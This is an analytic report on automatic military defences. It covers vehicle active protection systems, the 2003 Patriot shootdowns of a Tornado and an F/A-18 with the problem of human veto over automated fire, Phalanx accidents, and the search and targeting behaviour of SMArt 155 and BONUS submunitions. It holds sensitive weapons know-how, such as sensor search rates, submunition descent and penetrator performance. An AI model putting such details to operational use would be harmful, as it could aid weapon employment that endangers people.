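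Iron Curtain, which the Virginia company Artis began developing in 2004, instead fires only when the threat is centimetres from the vehicle. In the improved version, the charges point upwards and downwards, across the path of the rocket. They are meant to make the incoming explosive burn instead of detonating. Dean notes that the short distance reduces the risk to soldiers and civilians who might otherwise be in the line of fire.

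Rheinmetall's StrikeShield, a German system, also uses a directed blast close to the vehicle. The company gives the system's reaction time as 560 microseconds, in which a grenade flying at 200 metres per second covers 11 centimetres. Intercepting a grenade this close to the vehicle requires such a fast reaction, and a launcher that has to turn first would be too slow.

Waiting until a threat is close before intercepting it can damage the vehicle. In trials on the Stryker, a wheeled troop carrier, that ended in March 2018, Iron Curtain intercepted threats better than it had in tests in 2011 and 2014. But DOT&E reported that it regularly damaged the vehicle's armour even when the interception succeeded. It also had trouble in low light and simulated rain. Iron Curtain already added 5,700 pounds (2.6 tonnes) to the Stryker, which would have needed thicker armour as well. The Army dropped the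 system in August 2018. *Uncertain fate for active protection on Army's combat vehicles* (Defense News, 2023) reported that it had worked in concept but would have taken too much time and money to mature.

| Design | What stops the rocket | Where | Who is most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drozd | Rocket with fragments | Ahead of the turret | Infantry in front |
| Arena | Fragments driven downwards | Close around the tank | Infantry within 20–30 m |
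| Trophy | Burst of penetrators | Up to 10 m out or more | People between tank and rocket |
| Iron Fist | Exploding grenade | Away from the vehicle | People near the burst |
| Iron Curtain | Charges on the vehicle | Centimetres away | The vehicle and its crew |

### Fitting Iron Fist to the Bradley

The US Army chose Iron Fist for trials on the Bradley in 2016. It expected a light installation, and Defense Daily's *Army's vehicle missile shields hold pending better testing* gave the added weight as 450 pounds. DOT&E later put it at 1,543 pounds, and by 2022 at 1,780 (about 800 kilograms). The older Bradleys then in service could not generate enough electricity to run the system, so the Army had to wait for the newer A4 model.

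In the first test phase, which ended in August 2018, Iron Fist countered only half of the incoming threats, Lieutenant Colonel Mario Iglesias, the Army's manager for the new Bradley, said in Defense News' *With issues resolved, Bradley to get Iron Fist protection system* (2023). DOT&E named interceptors that failed to explode and launchers that lost power as the two leading causes. Neither involves recognising a rocket, so a better algorithm would not have fixed them. The trial involved at most 50 firings. With 50, a measured rate of 50 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 36 to 64 per cent.

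Elbit and its American partner, General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems, then moved and retuned the radars and optical sensors, rearranged the cabling and changed the interceptor. For Iglesias, the biggest change was the new software that identifies threats and calculates a response. DOT&E expected the next phase to start in late 2020, but it ran from February to September 2022.

This time the Army fired many more shots, some of them in rain and mud or among buildings and other vehicles, and Iron Fist countered 70 per cent. If each interception succeeds or fails independently, the chance of stopping two rockets fired together rises from 25 per cent to 49, so at least one would still get through about half the time.

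*Army announces improved test results in lightweight active protection systems* (Dunn, 2023) quotes the Army general in charge of combat vehicles as "very pleased". DOT&E agreed that performance had improved but found remaining deficiencies and declined to judge the system's effectiveness. Because the contractor repeatedly changed the software and calibration during the tests, the 70 per cent figure may not describe any one version of Iron Fist. The last version may have been better than the average, or the changes may have suited the particular shots on the range. Only repeating the tests with a fixed design could settle this, and the Army promised to do so before a trial with soldiers in fiscal year 2025.

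In January 2023 the Army judged Iron Fist good enough for a brigade of 138 Bradleys but had no funds to buy it, and it still had none that October. Breaking Defense (2024) reported in March 2024 that the Army had shifted money to buy the system for "dozens" of vehicles. In January 2026 Elbit Systems (2026) announced a much larger order, a 228-million-dollar contract to supply Iron Fist for Bradleys over three years. Defence24 reported that by October two brigades of the 1st Cavalry Division had received their first vehicles, with Iron Fist still under an experimental designation.

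Little has been published about the promised retest. Neither DOT&E's *FY 2024 Annual Report* nor its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has an entry for the Bradley or for active protection. The most recent public rate for a system that American crews now rely on is therefore four years old and comes from a design that was still changing. The system may well perform much better now. Buyers elsewhere seem content. *Elbit sells new batch of Iron Fist protective kit for CV90 vehicles* (Greenberg, 2026) reported another sale in January 2026, for a Swedish-built infantry vehicle, after a live-fire demonstration in Europe.

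The same month, Elbit released a video of Iron Fist shooting down quadcopters and small fixed-wing drones. TWZ points out that the date of the tests is unclear and that the drones came in either roughly level or at about 45 degrees. Attacks in Ukraine often come from almost straight above. Elbit had already shown the Army a drone interception in Israel by January 2023, using the system as fitted to the Bradley. Nobody has published how many drones Iron Fist missed. A Bradley has two launchers with two ready interceptors each, so a handful of cheap drones could use up all four shots. One of the crew must then climb out and reload by hand, according to Defence24.

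### When a correct interception hurts someone

An active protection system can injure people outside the vehicle even when the radar tracks a real rocket, the computer correctly predicts a hit and the interceptor destroys the rocket. The interceptor's fragments or blast may reach them, the incoming warhead may go off in the air, or debris that keeps flying towards the vehicle may hit them. These injuries may be lawful, because proportionality and precaution limit civilian harm without ruling it out, and proportionality does not count the army's own soldiers.

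Without an interception, the rocket explodes against the vehicle, which also throws metal at anyone beside it. An active protection system adds to the danger only to the extent that it moves the explosion closer to people, adds fragments of its own, or fires when the rocket would have done little harm. An interception 10 metres out may well be safer for someone sheltering against the hull, but it is worse for a soldier standing 10 metres from the vehicle.

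Tests have mostly measured the danger to the vehicle and its crew, not to people nearby. DOT&E warned in 2018 that a successful interception "does not imply the absence of residual damage" to the vehicle or its crew, and later trials fired live warheads to find out how much damage remained. In 2023 DOT&E reported that the armour of the Abrams adequately protects against debris from both the threat and the interceptor, but this applies only to people inside the vehicle. Dunn praises Iron Fist because its grenade explodes "away from the vehicle", which is safer for the crew but possibly more dangerous for a squad that has just got out.

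Rafael rejected this concern in March 2018, when the US Army was starting to put Trophy on its tanks. A company official, a former Israeli tank soldier, told Breaking Defense that Trophy would not shred friendly troops. The company said the risk of harm to nearby soldiers or civilians is below 1 per cent, even if the incoming warhead detonates. The official said Israeli infantry still take cover behind tanks in combat and have not changed that tactic because of Trophy. He also described documented interceptions in which the tank commander was unhurt despite having his head out of the hatch or, in one case, climbing out.

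The 1 per cent figure is hard to interpret because Rafael did not say what it is 1 per cent of. If it covers all interceptions, including those with nobody nearby, the risk to people who are nearby could be much higher. For example, if somebody is within reach in one interception out of 20, an overall risk of 1 per cent would mean a 20 per cent risk whenever a person was there. Even a small percentage adds up over this much combat. At a rate of 1 per cent, someone would be harmed in 30 of 3,000 interceptions.

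The stories about commanders are better evidence, but only about people in the hatch. Trophy fires outwards, so a commander there is behind the burst and about as safe as anyone outside the armour can be. Soldiers behind the tank are also well placed if the rocket comes from the front. But Trophy protects all sides, and if a rocket comes from the rear, those soldiers are between the launcher and the tank. Israeli infantry in a town can't know which side the next rocket will come from.

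There is little independent evidence against Rafael either. Centrum.cz's *Aktivní ochrana tanků*, a Czech article from September 2026, says commanders warn that Trophy's fragments can endanger their own soldiers in urban fighting, but it doesn't name the commanders or describe a case. It also agrees with Rafael that the penetrators fly close together, whereas Dean compares their pattern to a shotgun blast. A narrow cone would lower the chance of hitting someone, but it wouldn't reduce the harm to a person inside it.

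There is no public tally of injuries caused by any of these systems. The accounts of Drozd in Afghanistan are the closest thing to a record of harm, and they give no names or numbers. For Trophy, the public record is largely the maker's statement that exposed crewmen escaped unhurt. This is weak evidence of safety, partly because injuries would be hard to attribute. If a soldier is wounded beside a tank under rocket attack, the records will probably list him as wounded by the enemy unless a surgeon or investigator traces the fragments to their source.

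### Distance, zones and the off switch

The simplest way to protect infantry is to keep them away from the vehicle, and Arena's published danger zone gives them a distance in metres. Rafael's official said that Israeli soldiers already have standing instructions to stay well away from armoured vehicles to avoid being run over, but that under fire they ignore these instructions and crowd behind the tank. A safety case shouldn't rely much on a rule that soldiers break when the system is likely to fire.

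A crew can also stop the system from firing in certain directions. Trophy has safety zones for friendly troops, and American soldiers wanted something similar on the Bradley. In September 2022 the Army let senior sergeants try Iron Fist. According to DOT&E, they recommended that the commander be able to select protection zones and put them on standby while soldiers get in and out. They also asked for a warning about near misses so that the crew could find the shooter. The request for standby zones is the best independent sign of the danger, because it came from people who would be standing at the ramp. DOT&E told the Army to consider both requests.

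Whether to switch a zone off is a harder question than it looks, since a vehicle that has stopped to unload troops is also an easy target. Let a hit on the vehicle injure *H* people, inside and out, and let an interception injure *x* people outside. The system stops a fraction *s* of rockets, a failed interception does no more harm than the hit itself, the chance of an attack during unloading is *q*, and the chance of a needless shot is *f*. Leaving the system on then hurts fewer people on average if

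*q* · *s* · (*H* − *x*) > *f* · *x*

With the 70 per cent from the 2022 tests and invented casualty figures of *H* = 3 and *x* = 1, the condition becomes 1.4*q* > *f*. The crew should leave the system on unless a needless shot is at least 1.4 times as likely as an attack. This favours leaving it on in an ambush. In a depot or a friendly town, where *q* is close to zero, even a tiny false-alarm rate justifies switching it off. If an interception would hurt more people than a hit, the left side is negative and the system should be off in any case. The commander of a Bradley at a crowded ramp might face that situation, and has a few seconds to judge it.

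The formula also gives everyone equal weight, which the law does not. If the person beside the vehicle is a civilian, the commander may not simply weigh that injury against a soldier's and choose the lower total. Drills also help civilians least. Infantry can learn to stay out of an arc, and a commander can see his own squad leave by the ramp, but a family behind a shop window doesn't know that the tank outside has an interceptor or which way it will fire. The crew can close the arc facing the shop, but they would then have no protection against a rocket fired from the floor above the shop.

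## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: supervising an automatic defence that misidentifies aircraft

Vehicle systems have almost no public accident record, so the best evidence of how an automatic defence fails in combat comes from Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system. *Patriot*, a reference page from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the parts of a typical battery as a radar, a control station, support vehicles and several launchers. Unlike Trophy, Patriot protects an area, such as an air base or a body of troops, and hits targets tens of kilometres away. If human supervision works for any automatic defence, it should work for Patriot, because its crew watches a screen in the control station and may have a minute to think, compared with a few seconds at most for a tank crew.

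In its semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only when an operator authorises the shot. In its automatic mode, it fires unless a supervising operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

### The Tornado, 23 March

At 2.48 a.m. Kuwaiti time, a British Tornado bomber was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq when a Patriot missile hit it at just under 18,000 feet (5.5 kilometres), killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

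Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's emissions and so threatens the battery. It did so because of the aircraft's flight path and its lack of reply to identification friend or foe (IFF), the automatic query that friendly aircraft answer. The stored criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a bomber beginning its descent met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

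The crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. An IFF query got no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide, the rules of engagement allowed self-defence, and they fired. The board found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Identification failed on both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's transponder, the device that answers IFF queries, had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The ground crew had checked the encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but it did not have the codes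 for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft were using over Iraq. The board said only that the lack of these codes made the accident more likely, and they would not have helped if the fault had cut power to the whole transponder.

The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought a crew with a fuller picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

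The British board listed eight contributory factors, only one of which was the Tornado's own equipment. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the misidentification on the failure of the aircraft's transponder and said the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent. The board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but it counted the rules among the causes.

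### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that units kept the computer in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody switched them back to ready. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's study of the human errors in the shootdowns.

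On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18 fighters were near Karbala, in central Iraq, on their way back to their aircraft carrier. Accounts of what happened next differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relays Central Command's summary. One Patriot battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

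In Hawley's account, nobody meant to fire. Electromagnetic interference caused the computer to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars could produce such "ghost tracks" when they worked close together and followed the same aircraft. The officer directing the battle at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The officer either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker, which found the F/A-18 and no ballistic missile.

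Hawley's version is more convincing because it explains how Patriot could confuse a jet with a much faster missile, which Central Command's summary did not. It also means that the second battery's report added very little evidence that the target was a missile. Suppose each of two radars reports a false missile once in a thousand cases. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong together once in a million cases. If interference between the radars causes the errors, both may be wrong together once in a thousand.

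Neither account gives the number of seconds the crews had. Hawley considers ballistic missile engagements too fast and too complex for direct human control, so the crews probably had less time than the one that shot down the Tornado. Operators can still abort a Patriot missile in flight. Central Command decided that no punishment was warranted, but Hawley writes that an Army board later recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not stopped the engagement. He thought this was unfair and that the board had judged with hindsight.

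Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt. Ding counts this among Patriot's friendly-fire incidents and calculates a rate of three in 12 engagements, or 25 per cent. But the battery never fired at the F-16, so two out of 11, or 18 per cent, is a better figure for the share of wrong shots.

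### Why a rare error spoiled so many shots

The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory panel to the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The panel counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

The panel found three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. The encrypted IFF mode worked very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a fix. Air defence systems did not share a common picture of the sky, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's software, displays and procedures suited heavy missile attacks, in which operators have to leave the work to the computer, but this war had few missiles and many friendly aircraft, with roughly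 4,000 coalition flights for each missile engaged.

That ratio explains how a system can be very accurate and still be wrong in a large share of its shots. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down two of them, about one in 20,500. If another war had the same number of friendly flights but 900 enemy missiles, the same error rate would produce two wrong shots among 902, or about 0.2 per cent, and crews would be right to trust the computer almost completely. In 2003 there were far fewer enemy missiles, so the computer deserved much less trust even at the same accuracy.

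The comparison is rough, since many flights never came near a Patriot battery. But it shows why a success rate from one war is a poor guide to how far to trust an alarm in another.

### How a person with a veto fails to use it

In 2004 the head of the Army's air defence branch, Major General Michael Vane, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent months studying the shootdowns and concluded that the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Their findings and those of the British inquiry show the steps that have to go right for a crew to veto an automatic engagement.

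The operator has to be paying attention when the track appears. People are bad at watching a screen for hours when nothing unusual happens, and automation gives them less to do and more indicators to monitor. An operator who has not been following the air battle must first spend part of the minute working out what is going on.

Next, the operator has to suspect that the computer is wrong. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw the computer's conclusion, a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, but not the evidence behind it. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms, and had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley calls this automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on the machine that amounts to handing it control.

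Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few friendly aircraft to hit. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told units not to use the automatic mode. The Army came to trust the mode in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed automatic fire against Iraq's Scud missiles, and it was very pleased with the results. It then cut training and put less experienced crews in charge. Hawley had warned against this in a 1992 paper. An Army specialist who read the paper after the shootdowns told him that it had predicted everything that went wrong.

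An operator who doubts the computer's classification still needs evidence to check it against, and the Patriot crew had almost none. The IFF query gave them no new information, because the computer had already used the missing reply in its classification. Headquarters might have known that a pair of Tornados was due back, but the battery could reach it only through a neighbouring unit.

Then the operator has to accept the risk of being wrong. Let *p* be the chance that the track is a real missile, and suppose that a real missile would kill *n* soldiers while a mistaken shot would kill the two people in an aircraft. Holding fire costs fewer lives on average only if

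2(1 − *p*) > *n* · *p*, that is, *p* < 2 / (2 + *n*)

With ten soldiers at risk (an invented number), the crew should hold fire only if it thinks the chance of a real missile is below about 17 per cent. Patriot's record over the whole war, nine real missiles in 11 engagements, would put that chance at about 82 per cent. A crew that had only the alarm to guide it would therefore fire every time, even if it valued the airmen's lives as highly as its own. The veto is useful only if the crew has other information.

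Finally, the operator has to use the right control in time. In automatic mode, hesitating has the same effect as approving the shot. Hawley's main complaint about the mode is that it is nearly all or nothing, with few points where an operator can influence the engagement. The standby arrangement was an improvised attempt to add such a point, but on 2 April an officer using it caused a launch by giving an order he thought was only preparatory.

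All five steps have to succeed. If each worked four times out of five, independently of the others, the veto would work about one time in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The four-in-five figure is invented, but the example shows why having a person at the console is a weak safeguard by itself. Hawley goes further and says that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

A veto over Trophy's longer-range interceptions looked feasible on timing alone, but a tank crew would face the same problems as the Patriot crew and have eight seconds to decide instead of sixty.

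### Two accidents with Phalanx

The Phalanx naval gun, which checks an object's speed and course but not whose it is, has had similar accidents. On 25 February 1991 Iraq fired missiles towards the battleship USS Missouri, which released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in its automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit the Missouri but killed nobody.

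In June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, an American A-6 bomber was towing a practice target for the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri. The ship's Phalanx gun shot down the bomber instead, and both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators found that an officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's range.

The Jarrett's crew had left the gun set to select a target automatically while a friendly ship was nearby. On the Yūgiri, a person gave the order to fire, but at the wrong moment, and the gun could not distinguish the aircraft from its intended target. Both accidents depended on when and where people let the gun fire.

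### Can training, procedures and better equipment fix it?

Defenders of automatic air defence can fairly reply that these were ordinary failures that could be fixed by ordinary means, without giving up automatic defence. The Tornado would probably have survived if its IFF had worked, if the battery's criteria had been tighter, or if the Patriot crew had waited a little longer.

The British board's report led to recommendations for a cockpit warning whenever the Tornado's IFF failed in any way, and for a check with a controller after every take-off. By May 2004 the ministry was putting them into effect. In the United States, the Army increased oversight of decisions to fire and began training crews on cases like those of 2003, including how to question the computer's classification. It also replaced the standby workaround with a Patriot setting called Weapon Safe, which requires the operator's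 explicit consent before the system engages a track.

After the second shootdown the Air Force, which controls Patriot's engagements, stopped batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley says that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, since ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to request approval. Iraq happened to fire no more of them. Weapon Safe involves the same trade-off between preventing mistaken shots and stopping missiles in time. Requiring consent for each shot makes sense when one ambiguous track appears in a crowded sky, but it could overwhelm the crew in a mass attack, and Hawley himself supports highly automatic operation against such attacks. The crew's difficulty is knowing which situation it is in and switching modes before the situation changes.

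It is more doubtful whether armies will apply the remedies before an accident. Ding notes that operational tests before 2003 had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but that nobody corrected the fault or taught operators about it. He blames the way the Pentagon buys software, in which officials set the requirements at the start, a contractor builds to them, and soldiers try the result at the end, when changes cost too much. He doubts that more experienced crews would have prevented the shootdowns, because they would still have had little time and information to overrule the computer.

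Hawley agrees about the buying process but puts more weight on expertise. Operators need several years to become competent, and the Army usually reassigns them before then. In 2017 he wrote that training was still not much longer than before the war and that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

Hawley calls the shootdowns "normal accidents", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow for failures that are inevitable in systems with many closely linked parts. Ding objects that most of the causes were known in advance. Ding's argument is stronger for the Tornado, because many separate precautions could have prevented the loss. Hawley's label fits the F/A-18 better, because interference between radars combined with a workaround that commanders had adopted to prevent another accident.

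### Friendly fire since 2024

Recent cases suggest that putting people in charge of firing does not prevent misidentification. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the crew had mistaken the jet for a cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group then attacking the fleet. Nobody was seriously hurt. The Navy published its investigation a year later, and Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, reports that it found the shootdown entirely avoidable.

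Part of the cause was again a failed identification system. According to The Washington Times (2025), the ship's control room had just changed shifts, and the new operators did not know that its IFF had malfunctioned. The returning jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts, although other data should have shown that they were friendly. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion across the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup", its term for speaking up when a colleague is making a mistake, on the cruiser. The Navy did not attribute the shot to a computer firing by itself.

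On 2 March 2026, in the first days of the American and Israeli war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. NDTV's *From Aircraft To Lives* described the loss as an error by operators of Kuwaiti air defence systems working under Iranian missile fire. The Egyptian news site Elbalad later reported, citing CBS News, that a Kuwaiti fighter jet shot them down. If so, a pilot probably fired, and the case is of little use for judging automatic ground defences.

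An American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Central Command's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). That rules out a ground battery, but Central Command did not say in its statement whether software on the other aircraft had helped to pick the target.

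## SMArt 155 and BONUS: artillery shells whose submunitions search for vehicles

Unlike a Patriot crew, which can abort its missile in flight, a gun crew cannot stop a SMArt 155 or BONUS shell after firing it. The shell opens over the target area and releases two sensor-fuzed submunitions, which search for vehicles and attack them automatically.

SMArt 155, made by a joint venture of the German companies Diehl and Rheinmetall, entered service with the German army around 2000. BONUS, a Swedish and French design, reached its first unit in 2003. Both fit the 155-millimetre howitzers that NATO armies already own, and both were developed because ordinary artillery is bad at destroying tanks. An unguided shell fired from 20 kilometres away rarely hits a vehicle, and fragments from a near miss seldom stop a tank. *Cluster weapons* (Dullum, 2008), a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment,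 estimates that a shell with two searching submunitions costs about 40,000 euros, compared with 3,000 for a cluster shell full of small bomblets, but is about ten times as cost-effective against armour.

### From the gun to the search

The gun crew chooses where to aim. Before firing, gunners work out the distance to the target and program when the shell will open, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian troops destroyed the T-90M with a BONUS round*. A BONUS shell opens between 800 and 2,200 metres above the ground.

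The submunitions leave the shell fast and spinning, so they have to slow down before they can search. SMArt uses a ballute, a cross between a balloon and a parachute, to lose most of its speed, and then a parachute to steady its fall. Each BONUS submunition leaves the shell inside a container that reduces its speed and spin. Instead of a parachute, it then unfolds two small asymmetric wings that make it spin down like a maple seed.

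The submunition spins as it falls, tilted so that its sensor points down at about 30 degrees from the vertical. The spot the sensor observes circles on the ground, and the circle shrinks as the submunition descends, tracing an inward spiral.

According to *155 BONUS Sensor Fuzed Munitions*, a presentation to an American ammunition symposium (Gerhardsson, 2002), the BONUS submunition falls at 45 metres per second and turns 15 times per second, so it drops 3 metres with each turn. It starts searching at a height of 175 metres, scanning a circle 100 metres in radius. The radius shrinks in proportion to height, by about 1.7 metres per turn, which matches the spacing between scan lines shown in the slides. A tank is more than 3 metres wide, so the sensor should cross it at least once. The initial circle covers about 31,400 square metres, rounded up to 32,000 in the slides, and the submunition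 scans it in just under four seconds.

At the outer edge, the sensor spot travels 628 metres per turn at more than 9 kilometres per second, and crosses a tank 3 metres wide in about a third of a millisecond. According to Gerhardsson's slides, the warhead fires immediately on detection, so the sensor does not view the target again from another angle.

SMArt takes longer to search. Dullum gives its rate of descent as about 13 metres per second, and *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (Jenzen-Jones, 2021) gives its search area as 35,000 square metres. If it also looks down at 30 degrees, it must start searching at about 180 metres and continue for about 14 seconds.

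| | SMArt 155 | BONUS |
|---|---|---|
| Steadied by | Parachute | Two small wings |
| Rate of descent | About 13 m/s | 45 m/s |
| Search area of one submunition | 35,000 m² (first version 15,000 m²) | 32,000 m² |
| Duration of search (calculated) | About 14 s | About 4 s |
| Sensors | Infrared, radar, radiometer | Infrared; later also laser profile |
| Longest range | 27.5 km | 35 km |

The parachute allows a simpler design and slow rotation, which helps the sensors, but Jenzen-Jones notes that it also leaves the submunition more exposed to wind and gives the enemy longer to react. In a steady wind of 10 metres per second, a submunition that drifted with the air would move 140 metres during SMArt's search and 40 metres during BONUS's. SMArt's drift would exceed the radius of its search area, so if gunners misjudge the wind, the submunition can search the wrong area.

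### Matching a vehicle to a profile

Infrared sensors pick out objects that are warmer or cooler than their surroundings. A running engine stands out, but so may a sun-baked rock or a fire. SMArt adds two millimetre-wave instruments, a small radar that measures distance and a radiometer that picks up natural radiation without emitting any. Bare metal reflects the cold sky, so it looks colder than soil to the radiometer. Dullum lists the radiometer as a way of finding objects under camouflage or vegetation. How SMArt's software combines the three readings is secret.

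The BONUS submunition in Gerhardsson's slides recognised targets by infrared alone and used a laser only to measure its own height above the ground. Work on a second version, the Mk II, began in 2001. Its laser also measures the profile of objects below, to better distinguish targets from other objects. According to Jenzen-Jones, the warhead fires only if an object's infrared signal matches a target and its profile is not too tall, too low or too wide.

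Requiring two matches helps most when the two sensors' errors are unrelated, unlike those of the Patriot radars that interfered with each other in 2003. A patch of rough ground that looks like a tank in infrared will rarely match one in the laser data as well. A large lorry with its engine running may match on both sensors, because it is a vehicle and so has both the heat and the shape of one. The laser can reject it only if its dimensions fall outside the limits the engineers set.

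### The shot, and what happens without one

In both weapons, the warhead is an explosive charge behind a shallow tantalum dish. The explosion turns the dish inside out and throws it as a solid slug at about 2 kilometres per second. At that speed it crosses 200 metres in a tenth of a second, while a vehicle driving at 36 kilometres an hour moves 1 metre. The slug strikes the roof, where the armour is usually thinnest, and Gerhardsson says it penetrates more than 100 millimetres. One hit does not always destroy a vehicle, and Dullum thinks it probably takes two to four.

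If nothing matches the profile, the submunition should destroy itself. BONUS does so when its time runs out or when it hits the ground. SMArt uses its radar to explode a few metres up, and if that fails, its battery drains within seconds, so the warhead has no power to fire. General Dynamics, which offers SMArt in the United States, advertises two redundant self-destruction mechanisms on its sales page, *155mm SMArt*. These features and the small number of submunitions per shell are why the treaty against cluster munitions does not ban either weapon.

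The back-up systems sometimes fail. In January 2023 a Russian Telegram channel published photographs of a BONUS submunition, apparently found in the Donetsk region of Ukraine, that had neither fired nor self-destructed, according to The Armourer's Bench's *Top Attack SMArt155 In Ukraine*. Bomb-disposal specialists whom Jenzen-Jones consulted consider unexploded submunitions of this general kind much less dangerous than ordinary bomblets, though still dangerous. He also asks whether the charge still forms a penetrator when a submunition self-destructs and, if so, where the penetrator goes. Self-destruction a few metres above a road is safer than leaving a dud there for years, but it endangers anyone walking there at the time.

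### The 2002 BONUS trial

Gerhardsson's slides include a table of mistakes as well as hits, which is rare for a weapon of this kind. The Swedish and French developers fired 14 shells in a qualification test and compared the result with their own computer simulation's prediction.

| Outcome for submunitions with a target in their search area | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Detected the target | 18 | 19 |
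| False alarm | 4 | 3 |
| Self-destructed on hitting the ground | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 25 |
| Hits on a target | 14 | 16 |

Of the 19 submunitions that detected a target, 16 hit it. That is 64 per cent of all 25, or slightly more than one hit per shell.

But 14 shells carry 28 submunitions, and the table covers only 25. Its heading limits it to submunitions that had a target in their search area, so the other three probably came down over ground without one or failed before they could search. If they did search empty ground, their results would be the only evidence from the trial of how often BONUS fires when there is no legitimate target.

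The slides also never define "false alarm". The most natural reading is that the submunition fired at something other than a target before its scan reached the real one. It may have fired at a warm patch of ground, a wreck or a decoy, or because the sensor malfunctioned. It is very unlikely to have fired at a bus, because test ranges do not normally have any.

The close match between prediction and result is weaker evidence for the simulation than it looks, because with so few submunitions, three false alarms would have been roughly compatible with a prediction of one or of seven. The simulation's accuracy matters because the developers also used it to show that BONUS would work outside Europe. In July 2000 they recorded five types of desert terrain in Djibouti with the BONUS sensor, fed the recordings into the model, and concluded that performance was the same as in European conditions.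 For groups of vehicles in sand desert, the simulated attacks needed between 6 and 12 shells for an even chance of killing 30 per cent of the vehicles.

### When there is no target below

Every submunition in the table had a target to find. In war, the tank may have driven off, or the shell may have opened in the wrong place. The observed rates of 76 per cent for detection and 12 per cent for false alarms would then produce a very different mix of correct and mistaken shots.

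Suppose that only one submunition in five has a target below it, and that submunitions over empty ground also give false alarms 12 per cent of the time. Out of 100 submunitions, 20 have a target, and 76 per cent of these, or about 15, fire at it. All 100 can give a false alarm, and 12 do. That makes about 27 shots, of which 12, or 44 per cent, are false. In general, if *p* is the share of submunitions with a target below them,

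share of shots that are false = 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.76 · *p*)

| Submunitions with a target below | Shots at a target, per 100 submunitions | False alarms, per 100 | Share of shots that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76 | 12 | 14% |
| One in two | 38 | 12 | 24% |
| One in five | 15 | 12 | 44% |
| One in ten | 8 | 12 | 61% |

The Patriot batteries of 2003 had the same difficulty, with thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. A submunition's chance of coming down over a tank can easily be as low as one in five. This is the case if the gunners know only that the tank is within about 220 metres of their aiming point, because a circle of that radius is five times as large as a BONUS search area. A tank moving at 36 kilometres an hour covers 220 metres in 22 seconds, and a shell fired at long range is in the air for more than a minute.

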